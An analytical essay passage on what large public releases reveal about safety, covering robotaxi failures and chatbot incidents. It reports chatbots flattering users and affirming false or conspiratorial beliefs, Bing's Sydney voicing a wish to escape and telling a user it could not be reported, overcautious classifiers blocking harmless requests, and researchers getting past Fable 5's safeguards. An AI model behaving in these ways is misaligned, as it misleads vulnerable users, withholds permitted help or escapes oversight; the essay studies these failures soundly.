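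It may be fairer to compare driverless taxis with other taxis. A New York report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymos have fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a much higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, says the claim is wrong. Waymo says no public figures allow a proper comparison with taxi drivers, so the question is still open.

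Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. This keeps the comparison consistent but can hide the car's effect on other traffic. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing touched the Waymo, the comparison would omit this crash even if the Waymo had contributed to it.

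The five cities have hardly any snow, so the record provides little evidence about winter driving. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because its figures for human mileage are annual averages.

### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test whether its cars reduce deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its 271 million miles may not be enough because fatal crashes are rare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which would be about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo could therefore have had at most one for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

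Waymo's count of about three serious crashes includes any fatal crashes it has classified, so its true number of fatal crashes could be above or below the human benchmark. Waymo has now driven more than the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed to show that self-driving cars have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers, but that figure assumes no deaths.

Who caused a death also matters. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) cites police as saying that a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The crash, which happened in August 2026, after the published data end, involved a Waymo but is hardly evidence that Waymo's software is dangerous.

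The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they include only crashes that people had, so they don't cover mistakes that only a machine would make, such as when a Cruise car tried to pull over with a woman under it.

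### Tesla's robotaxis and the Cybercab

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of ordinary Teslas and an employee in the front passenger seat. By September 2026 it also offered rides in five other cities in Texas and Florida, according to Condon (2026) in *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis a day after he began*. On 3 September Tesla added dozens of Cybercabs in Austin. These two-seat cars have no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal.

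NHTSA opened an audit the next day. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency wants to examine the process and technical data Tesla used to certify the Cybercab. The audit covers equipment rules, so Tesla could pass it without anyone learning how well the software drives.

Starting with dozens of cars limits both the harm from a bad fault and how much Tesla can learn. Fifty Cybercabs each driving 150 miles a day would cover about 2.7 million miles in a year. By RAND's figures, if none of them crashed, that would be enough to show that they crash no more often than human drivers, but not that they cause injuries no more often. Tesla has many more supervised cars, but their drivers can correct the software's mistakes, while a Cybercab passenger has no controls for doing so.

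Nobody outside Tesla can calculate its taxis' crash rate, because Waymo is the only company that volunteers full mileage figures, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS's president said the current data collection system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA, but this can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

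### Stopped school buses

Even perfect crash data would leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. The transport writer David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that the evidence for robotaxis was not yet good enough. He pointed out that they make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where police have their guns drawn. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that what matters is how often drivers put people in harm's way, and that Waymos do so about 80 to 90 percent less often than humans.

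The reply is convincing about crashes and injuries, but it doesn't settle the question of harms that nobody counts. In March 2026 a Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge Today notes that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must report.

School buses are the best-documented example. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In 2025, some Waymos slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 19 cases by late November.

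Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating all the affected cars on 17 November, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo reported no collisions.

The update didn't solve the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

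This doesn't prove that the update had no effect, because Waymo's cars have driven much more since then. If they encountered three times as many stopped buses after the update as before it, 60 percent of the incidents would still come after the update even if it had halved the failure rate. NHTSA hasn't published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

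Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the authorities pursue it, and schools close for much of the summer.

A larger fleet encounters stopped school buses more often, so growth probably exposed the fault sooner. But much of the known evidence came from a video and from the buses' own cameras, which would have worked just as well with fewer cars. About 3,000 cars were still under scrutiny for the same mistake a year after the first investigation, so for most of this period the larger fleet mainly increased the chance that a child would be hurt.

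Waymo had a similar problem when it moved onto freeways. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because the software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. Cars had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Driving millions of miles on city streets couldn't have shown how the cars would handle a closed freeway ramp, and the published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

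### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that they could go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and cars waiting in junctions blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

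Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The crossings weren't independent tests, because each car that asked for help made the others wait longer, so the record is less impressive than the same number of independent successes would be.

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this can happen. A company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, who each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. Normally each car needs help every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour, and hardly any cars wait. During a power cut, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. That is six requests per hour of driving, so the workers can keep only 200 cars moving. The other 800 are stuck at any given moment, for about 40 minutes each time.

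With only 100 cars, the same 20 workers would receive at most 600 requests an hour and would cope easily, but two workers would leave 80 cars stuck. The risk depends on the number of cars per worker, which a company that wants to make money will usually raise as it grows. Waymo said its confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages. It then updated the software to give cars information about regional power cuts and let them cross dark junctions more decisively.

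Growth without a matching increase in staff created a failure that the early service didn't have, and it meant that stalled cars blocked many junctions instead of a few. The power cut would have happened when it did whatever the fleet's size, but a well-staffed fleet of 50 could have driven through that night without trouble, and Waymo would have learned nothing about the queue.

### The freeze in Wuhan

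On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis in China stopped at the same time. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, which had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The police, who found out from a stream of phone calls, reported no injuries, but there were some minor collisions.

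A passenger named Lu was stranded for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while lorries passed on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he called the car's emergency help system useless. A video he provided showed calls to the number on the screen disconnecting automatically. Perhaps too many passengers were calling at once, but a fault in the phone system would have had the same effect.

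Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), but that phrase doesn't explain much. Stopping is often sensible when one car can no longer rely on its software, but much less so when a hundred cars stop at the same moment on fast roads.

If the fault was in a central system, it could have struck a fleet of ten just as easily, so the fleet's size may not have caused the failure or helped anyone discover it. But the size made the failure much harder to deal with. Police and staff can reach ten stranded cars fairly quickly, but in Wuhan they had to find at least a hundred in evening traffic.

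A few weeks later, China suspended new licences for driverless vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. The suspension also stopped expansion by Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

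## Chatbots released to everyone: failures found in days and failures found in years

Chatbot users can notice some failures, such as insults from a search engine, as quickly as passengers in Wuhan noticed that their taxis had stopped. But a chatbot can also harm someone by agreeing with them too readily for weeks, and they may enjoy every conversation. Microsoft and OpenAI each recognised an obvious fault within days of a release, but OpenAI did not publish its first estimates of how many users showed signs of severe distress until almost three years after it launched ChatGPT.

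### Bing's long conversations

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, as a limited preview for selected users in more than 169 countries, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. Within days, some users were getting hostile or bizarre replies. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a conversation in which the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney (an old Microsoft codename), that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it was in love with him.

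Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, said the trouble arose in chats of 15 or more questions. Microsoft gave two causes. In a long chat, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the user's tone, so an angry message could get an angry reply. The company expected few people to see this because it took a lot of prompting. Of the users who rated the chatbot's answers that week, 71 percent gave a thumbs-up, so the average rating did little to reveal the problem.

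On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and a reply) per chat and 50 a day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). In a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages. The cap was a quick fix because turns are easy to count, but it also ended long chats that were going well. Microsoft later raised it in steps to 15 turns per chat and 150 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

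Microsoft presented all this as a success for public testing. Its head of search, Jordi Ribas, wrote in *Building the New Bing* that the company had learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the lab. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

Ribas's claim is believable, but Scott's isn't. The fault appeared in long chats, and testers who have 1,000 ordinary chats will have only about ten with 50 or more messages. But testers could have had long chats on purpose. If one long, argumentative chat in 100 went badly wrong, 300 of them would give a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault. Twenty testers who each had four two-hour chats a day would finish them in four days.

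Microsoft had also received a warning from a user in India, who complained on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot named Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "You cannot report me to anyone." Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resembled those that other people got in February. According to Ben Schmidt, a data designer who drew attention to the complaint, the Microsoft representative on the forum had no idea what was going on.

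If the complaint was genuine, a user had told Microsoft about the failure 12 weeks before the cap, but the complaint apparently never reached anyone who understood it. The February release produced more failures, but it also put the chatbot in front of a journalist whose report Microsoft couldn't overlook. A support desk that passed on strange complaints might have alerted Microsoft to the problem with the users it already had.

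Microsoft said that Sydney was based on earlier models and that testing in India had begun in late 2020, so it could argue that the complaint was about a different system. But the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing in India without clearance from a safety board the two companies had set up. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed the test. This doesn't establish which model wrote the replies in the complaint, but even if it was an older one, Microsoft could have replayed the same conversation through the new model before releasing it.

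OpenAI had also apparently warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

### The GPT-4o update that testers liked

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too easily. It could also encourage their anger or urge them to act on impulse. Many users liked these faulty replies, so they had less reason to complain about them.

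OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

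The fault came from training. OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

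Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which resembles a canary release but compares how users react to the two versions. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. The model had also been trained to win users' approval, so if people rate flattering answers higher, more flattery counts as an improvement in both training and the test.

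A larger test would have made this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of balanced answers and 84 percent of flattering ones. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the four-point difference is about seven times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. With a million ratings each, it is about 74 times its standard error. The company correctly becomes more certain that users prefer the flattering version, but the test doesn't measure whether the answers are good for them.

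Users also rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and gets an enthusiastic yes may press thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting months later. OpenAI could have asked users about the advice a few weeks later, or given the model some terrible plans and checked how often it praised them. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it.

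OpenAI's one useful warning came from the expert testers who chat with each new model before release. Some of them said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. The other test results were good, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

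Public use exposed in three days a fault that all of OpenAI's formal tests had missed. A defender of early release could cite this, and OpenAI makes a similar argument about subtle changes in tone. But a few experts had already sensed the problem, and finding it didn't require exposing everyone who used ChatGPT. If OpenAI had held the rollout at 1 percent over the weekend, it would still have reached about five million weekly users. Instead, it expanded from a small test to everyone in two days, which left hardly any time to learn from the steps in between.

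Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers may describe faults in more detail than a thumbs-up allows, but they are a selected group and may be especially fond of ChatGPT.

### When the user has no complaint

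A hypothetical man suspects that his neighbours are spying on him. Each evening he tells a chatbot about a parked van or a flickering light, and it agrees that this is suspicious. He gives the answers a thumbs-up. After two months he stops speaking to his family, who don't believe him. He never reports a failure because he thinks the chatbot is the only one who understands. His sister sees that something is wrong, but she hasn't read the conversations and wouldn't know whom to tell.

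In the earlier model of a growing release, users reported one failure in ten, and the company recognised the pattern after about 50 failures. If users reported only one in 10,000, it would take about 50,000 failures. To find harm like this, a company has to search the conversations itself for signs of trouble, not only wait for complaints.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported the results of such a search as percentages, without a total number of users. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people using a figure of 800 million weekly users, which the Australian Psychological Society used for the same purpose.

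| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows add up to almost three million people, but this total is too high because some people show more than one of these signs.

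OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to detect conversations that show these problems in ordinary use. It warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, partly because even a good detector makes many mistakes when the thing being detected is rare.

Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that catches 80 percent of them will find 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else, that adds 240,000 people. The total is 560,000, the same as in the table, but more than 40 percent of the flags are wrong and the detector has missed 80,000 people who show signs. These error rates are invented. OpenAI didn't publish the real ones with its estimates, though it acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough of the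 true cases.

The percentages also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people would have been ill or suicidal even without it, and a good answer may have helped some of them. Estimating the harm would require a comparison, such as following similar people who do and don't use the chatbot, or who use different versions of it.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve how its newer model, GPT-5, responds to people in distress. ChatGPT now shows crisis hotlines more widely, suggests breaks during long sessions and sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI estimates that in recent real use, answers that broke its guidelines became 65 percent less common in conversations about mental health and about suicide, and about 80 percent less common in those about emotional reliance.

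These are relative reductions, so they don't show how common the bad answers were originally. A fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent and a fall from 1 percent to 0.35 percent are both 65 percent reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many bad answers. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations found smaller reductions in undesirable answers, of 39 to 52 percent. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even a perfect automatic test's results would sometimes differ from a reasonable psychiatrist's judgment.

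OpenAI already tested every new model on how it handles suicide and self-harm, and now also tests how it handles other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance. It also built a set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and estimates that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in them. More than two and a half years earlier, Bing had shown that a chatbot that behaves well for a few turns can behave badly after many.

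### Anthropic's study of weakened judgement

Distress is only one sign that a conversation may be going wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for ones that could reduce a person's control over their own life. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

They looked for three kinds of risk. A chatbot may lead someone to believe false things, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against them. A user may let the chatbot make their moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Or the user may hand over personal decisions and actions, for instance by sending a lover whatever message the chatbot writes. Asking for help with a spreadsheet doesn't count, because it rarely involves a person's values.

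In August 2025, privacy rules made it hard for Anthropic's engineers to examine Claude's bad answers. Sharma and colleagues used a tool named Clio, which has models read the conversations in place of researchers. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each risk and wrote a short description of what happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone. The researchers worked from these summaries and the counts.

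Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two risks was severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

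The averages hide large differences between topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. A beta made up mostly of software developers would have made the product look much safer than it was for people who wanted marriage advice.

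These figures describe a potential for harm, but the researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have taken regretted or otherwise inauthentic actions in 0.018 percent. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had supported. Others had sent messages Claude had written to a partner or relative and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

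Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because most people don't return to tell a chatbot how things turned out. The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow the man with the suspicious neighbours from one evening to the next. Clio's privacy protection therefore makes harm that builds up over weeks harder to detect, because it may look mild in any single conversation.

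The grading is another weak point. More than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so grading a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement. Severe cases are only about one in 1,300, so a small number of such mistakes could change their rate considerably. The summaries also didn't always match the conversations. The study's rates are best treated as rough estimates for Claude, and other chatbots' rates could be quite different.

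### Ratings that hide the harm

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits what OpenAI learned from GPT-4o. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were lower than average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but higher than average when they had apparently come to believe something false. A company could therefore find some of the regretted messages by reviewing conversations with low ratings, but it might need to study highly rated ones to find the false beliefs.

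The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the general danger was already known. In 2023, Sharma and others had studied how language models tend to give answers that users rate highly instead of accurate ones.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer and supplies a reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were neither much better nor much worse than average. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which seems to have prevented the strong pull towards agreement that raw thumbs-up ratings might have produced. But it didn't reliably steer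 Claude away from taking over users' judgement. Sharma and colleagues suggest rewarding models for how people fare in the longer term, and having chatbots check in with users from time to time.

The researchers also used the rated conversations to trace a rough history. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued for months, so the new models probably weren't the only cause. Users discussed personal topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

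Better models could also raise the share of rated conversations that carry a risk. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 rated conversations carry a risk and many of the others are complaints about broken code. If the next model writes better code and 500 of those complaints disappear, the share doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent, although the number of conversations that carry a risk hasn't changed. The researchers couldn't check the trend against ordinary conversations, because Anthropic keeps those for only a limited time. This limit protects users' privacy, but it can also prevent a company that discovers a new kind of harm from finding out when it began.

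### How many users the measurements needed

A laboratory could hardly have produced these rates. If n people use a chatbot for a week and a share p of them shows a particular sign, the typical random error in the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

1/√(np)

To bring this down to 10 percent, a company needs about 100 cases. That takes about 143,000 users at OpenAI's rate for psychosis or mania, and about 132,000 conversations at the rate Anthropic's study found for severe risk of false beliefs. Researchers can't easily recruit that many people and wait for some of them to have a crisis. Actors or invented prompts can test how a model responds to a crisis, but not how often real users have one.

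That is a strong argument for studying real use, but a weaker one for unlimited growth. OpenAI had more than 5,000 times as many weekly users as this calculation requires. The extra users would let it measure rarer problems or compare countries and age groups, but they would not correct a detector's systematic mistakes, which would be the same with 800 million people as with 143,000.

ChatGPT also had enough users to measure these problems long before October 2025, but OpenAI first had to define them. For example, it had to decide what counted as unhealthy attachment and then build a way to find it among a vast number of ordinary messages. People could confide in ChatGPT before OpenAI had done either. In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work, and that it hadn't seen as much of this use a year earlier. Its research on emotional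 reliance wasn't yet part of the tests a new model had to pass.

These detectors could now make staged rollouts more useful. By the formula for canaries, a week of data from eight million users, 1 percent of the total, could usually show whether a new model caused a relative increase of about 5 percent in the rate of apparent psychosis or mania. That could catch a change like the GPT-4o update if it quickly affected what vulnerable people wrote, but it would miss harm that takes three months to appear.

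To detect harm that develops slowly, a company would have to keep a group of users on one version for months and compare them with people on another. Chatbot companies rarely go that long without updating their products. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so someone whose beliefs changed over six months would probably have talked to several versions. Even if the company learned that this person had been harmed, it might not know which update to reverse.

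## Restricted and public tiers of the strongest AI models in 2026

Most of the failures so far happened to people who weren't looking for them. But the strongest AI models of 2026 can find flaws in other people's software and write code that exploits them, so developers also have to worry about users who try to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with access tiers that place fewer restrictions on vetted organisations than on the public.

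The earlier formulas don't work well for such users because they treat each conversation as a random draw, while an attacker keeps trying until something works and then repeats it. A specialist might find in an afternoon a jailbreak that ordinary users wouldn't find in a billion conversations, and anyone can copy it once the specialist posts it online. A long clean record with ordinary users is therefore very weak evidence that the safeguards will stop attackers.

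### Mythos Preview and its vetted users

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the launch partners. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers got a similarly capable model.

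The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious.

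Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Fifty organisations and one company's scans had already produced more findings than people could handle, so a million extra users would mainly have added to the backlog.

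These results show what the model can do when skilled people use it, but they provide little evidence about whether safeguards would stop a criminal, because the partners were doing work Anthropic wanted done. In the same update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Anthropic released one 18 days later, after doubling the number of staff working on the problem.

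### One model in two tiers

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced about 150 new organisations in the programme.

The main difference is in the classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. If they flag a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user is told. The classifiers look for dangerous cybersecurity work and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. They also redirect most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic deliberately made them strict enough to catch many harmless requests too, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

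Even if classifiers interrupt only a small percentage of sessions, they can affect many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they interrupt 4 percent of ten million sessions, or 400,000, and that one session in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, or 1,000 in total. Even if the classifiers catch every attempt, they also interrupt about 400 harmless sessions for each one. That could be justified if a single successful attempt would be disastrous, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better for the interrupted users than a refusal.

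Before the launch, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful uses. The researchers spent over 1,000 hours without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it could catch them in time.

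By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a discovery show only that similar testers would make fewer than three discoveries per 1,000 hours. Anthropic later said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 2,000 of them, with similar skills, each spent an hour a day on the problem, this bound would allow up to six discoveries a day. The true rate could be far lower, but the test was too short to show that.

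Developers worry less about narrow jailbreaks, which work only for a particular task, than about universal ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that July, explains that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If an attack takes 100 steps and the attacker's narrow jailbreaks work half the time, the attacker needs about 200 tries. The safeguards block about 100 of them, and each block gives the developer a chance to notice the account. With a universal jailbreak that works 99 percent of the time, the safeguards would block only about one try.

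### The suspension of Fable 5

Amazon researchers testing the newly released Fable 5 found a way past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

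At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening it imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models without government approval, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

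A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". In this person's view, Anthropic should have fixed the problem or paused access, but it dismissed the bypass as an isolated case. An administration official said other companies' models were less worrying because they hadn't reached Mythos's level of ability.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that pulling models for such reasons would "essentially halt" new releases if the same standard applied across the industry.

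Later tests supported Anthropic's claim about other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the bypass as Amazon used it gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show whether it would have worked for something more dangerous. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the model's special abilities, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This makes the worse possibility less likely, but Anthropic and the government took two weeks to review the evidence. A short pause on 12 June might have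 been reasonable while they checked, but the case for keeping the models from everyone until July is weaker.

The government had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The two were already in a dispute over military use of Claude. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after officials approved it, and that the National Security Agency wanted export controls even before Fable 5 came out. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and hadn't objected. Because this distrust may have contributed to the suspension, the suspension is a poor measure of how dangerous the bypass was.

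Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish by how much. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The suspension had also taken a defensive tool away from people who were using it to fix software.

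### Whether the public release led to the discovery

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and apparently found the bypass within two days. Before the launch, Anthropic, two governments and several outside organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. A defender of early release could reasonably say that this weakness was found only because the product was released.

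The people who found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards were specialists at a company that had belonged to Glasswing since April. Their work with Mythos Preview couldn't have revealed it, because Anthropic built those safeguards later. But Anthropic could have given them Fable 5 a week before everyone else. Some customers did have early access, but Anthropic then released the model to the general public in a single day.

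Amazon's reason for running the test is also unclear. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, an official request prompted the discovery, and the government could have made the same request before the launch. Amazon's researchers got access through the release, but their test didn't require giving hundreds of millions of other people access.

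Ordinary users did help reveal a different problem, as many complained that the safeguards blocked too much. People notice a blocked request immediately and have good reason to report it, so a public release is a good way to find this kind of failure. The problem was common enough that a smaller release would have revealed it too.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

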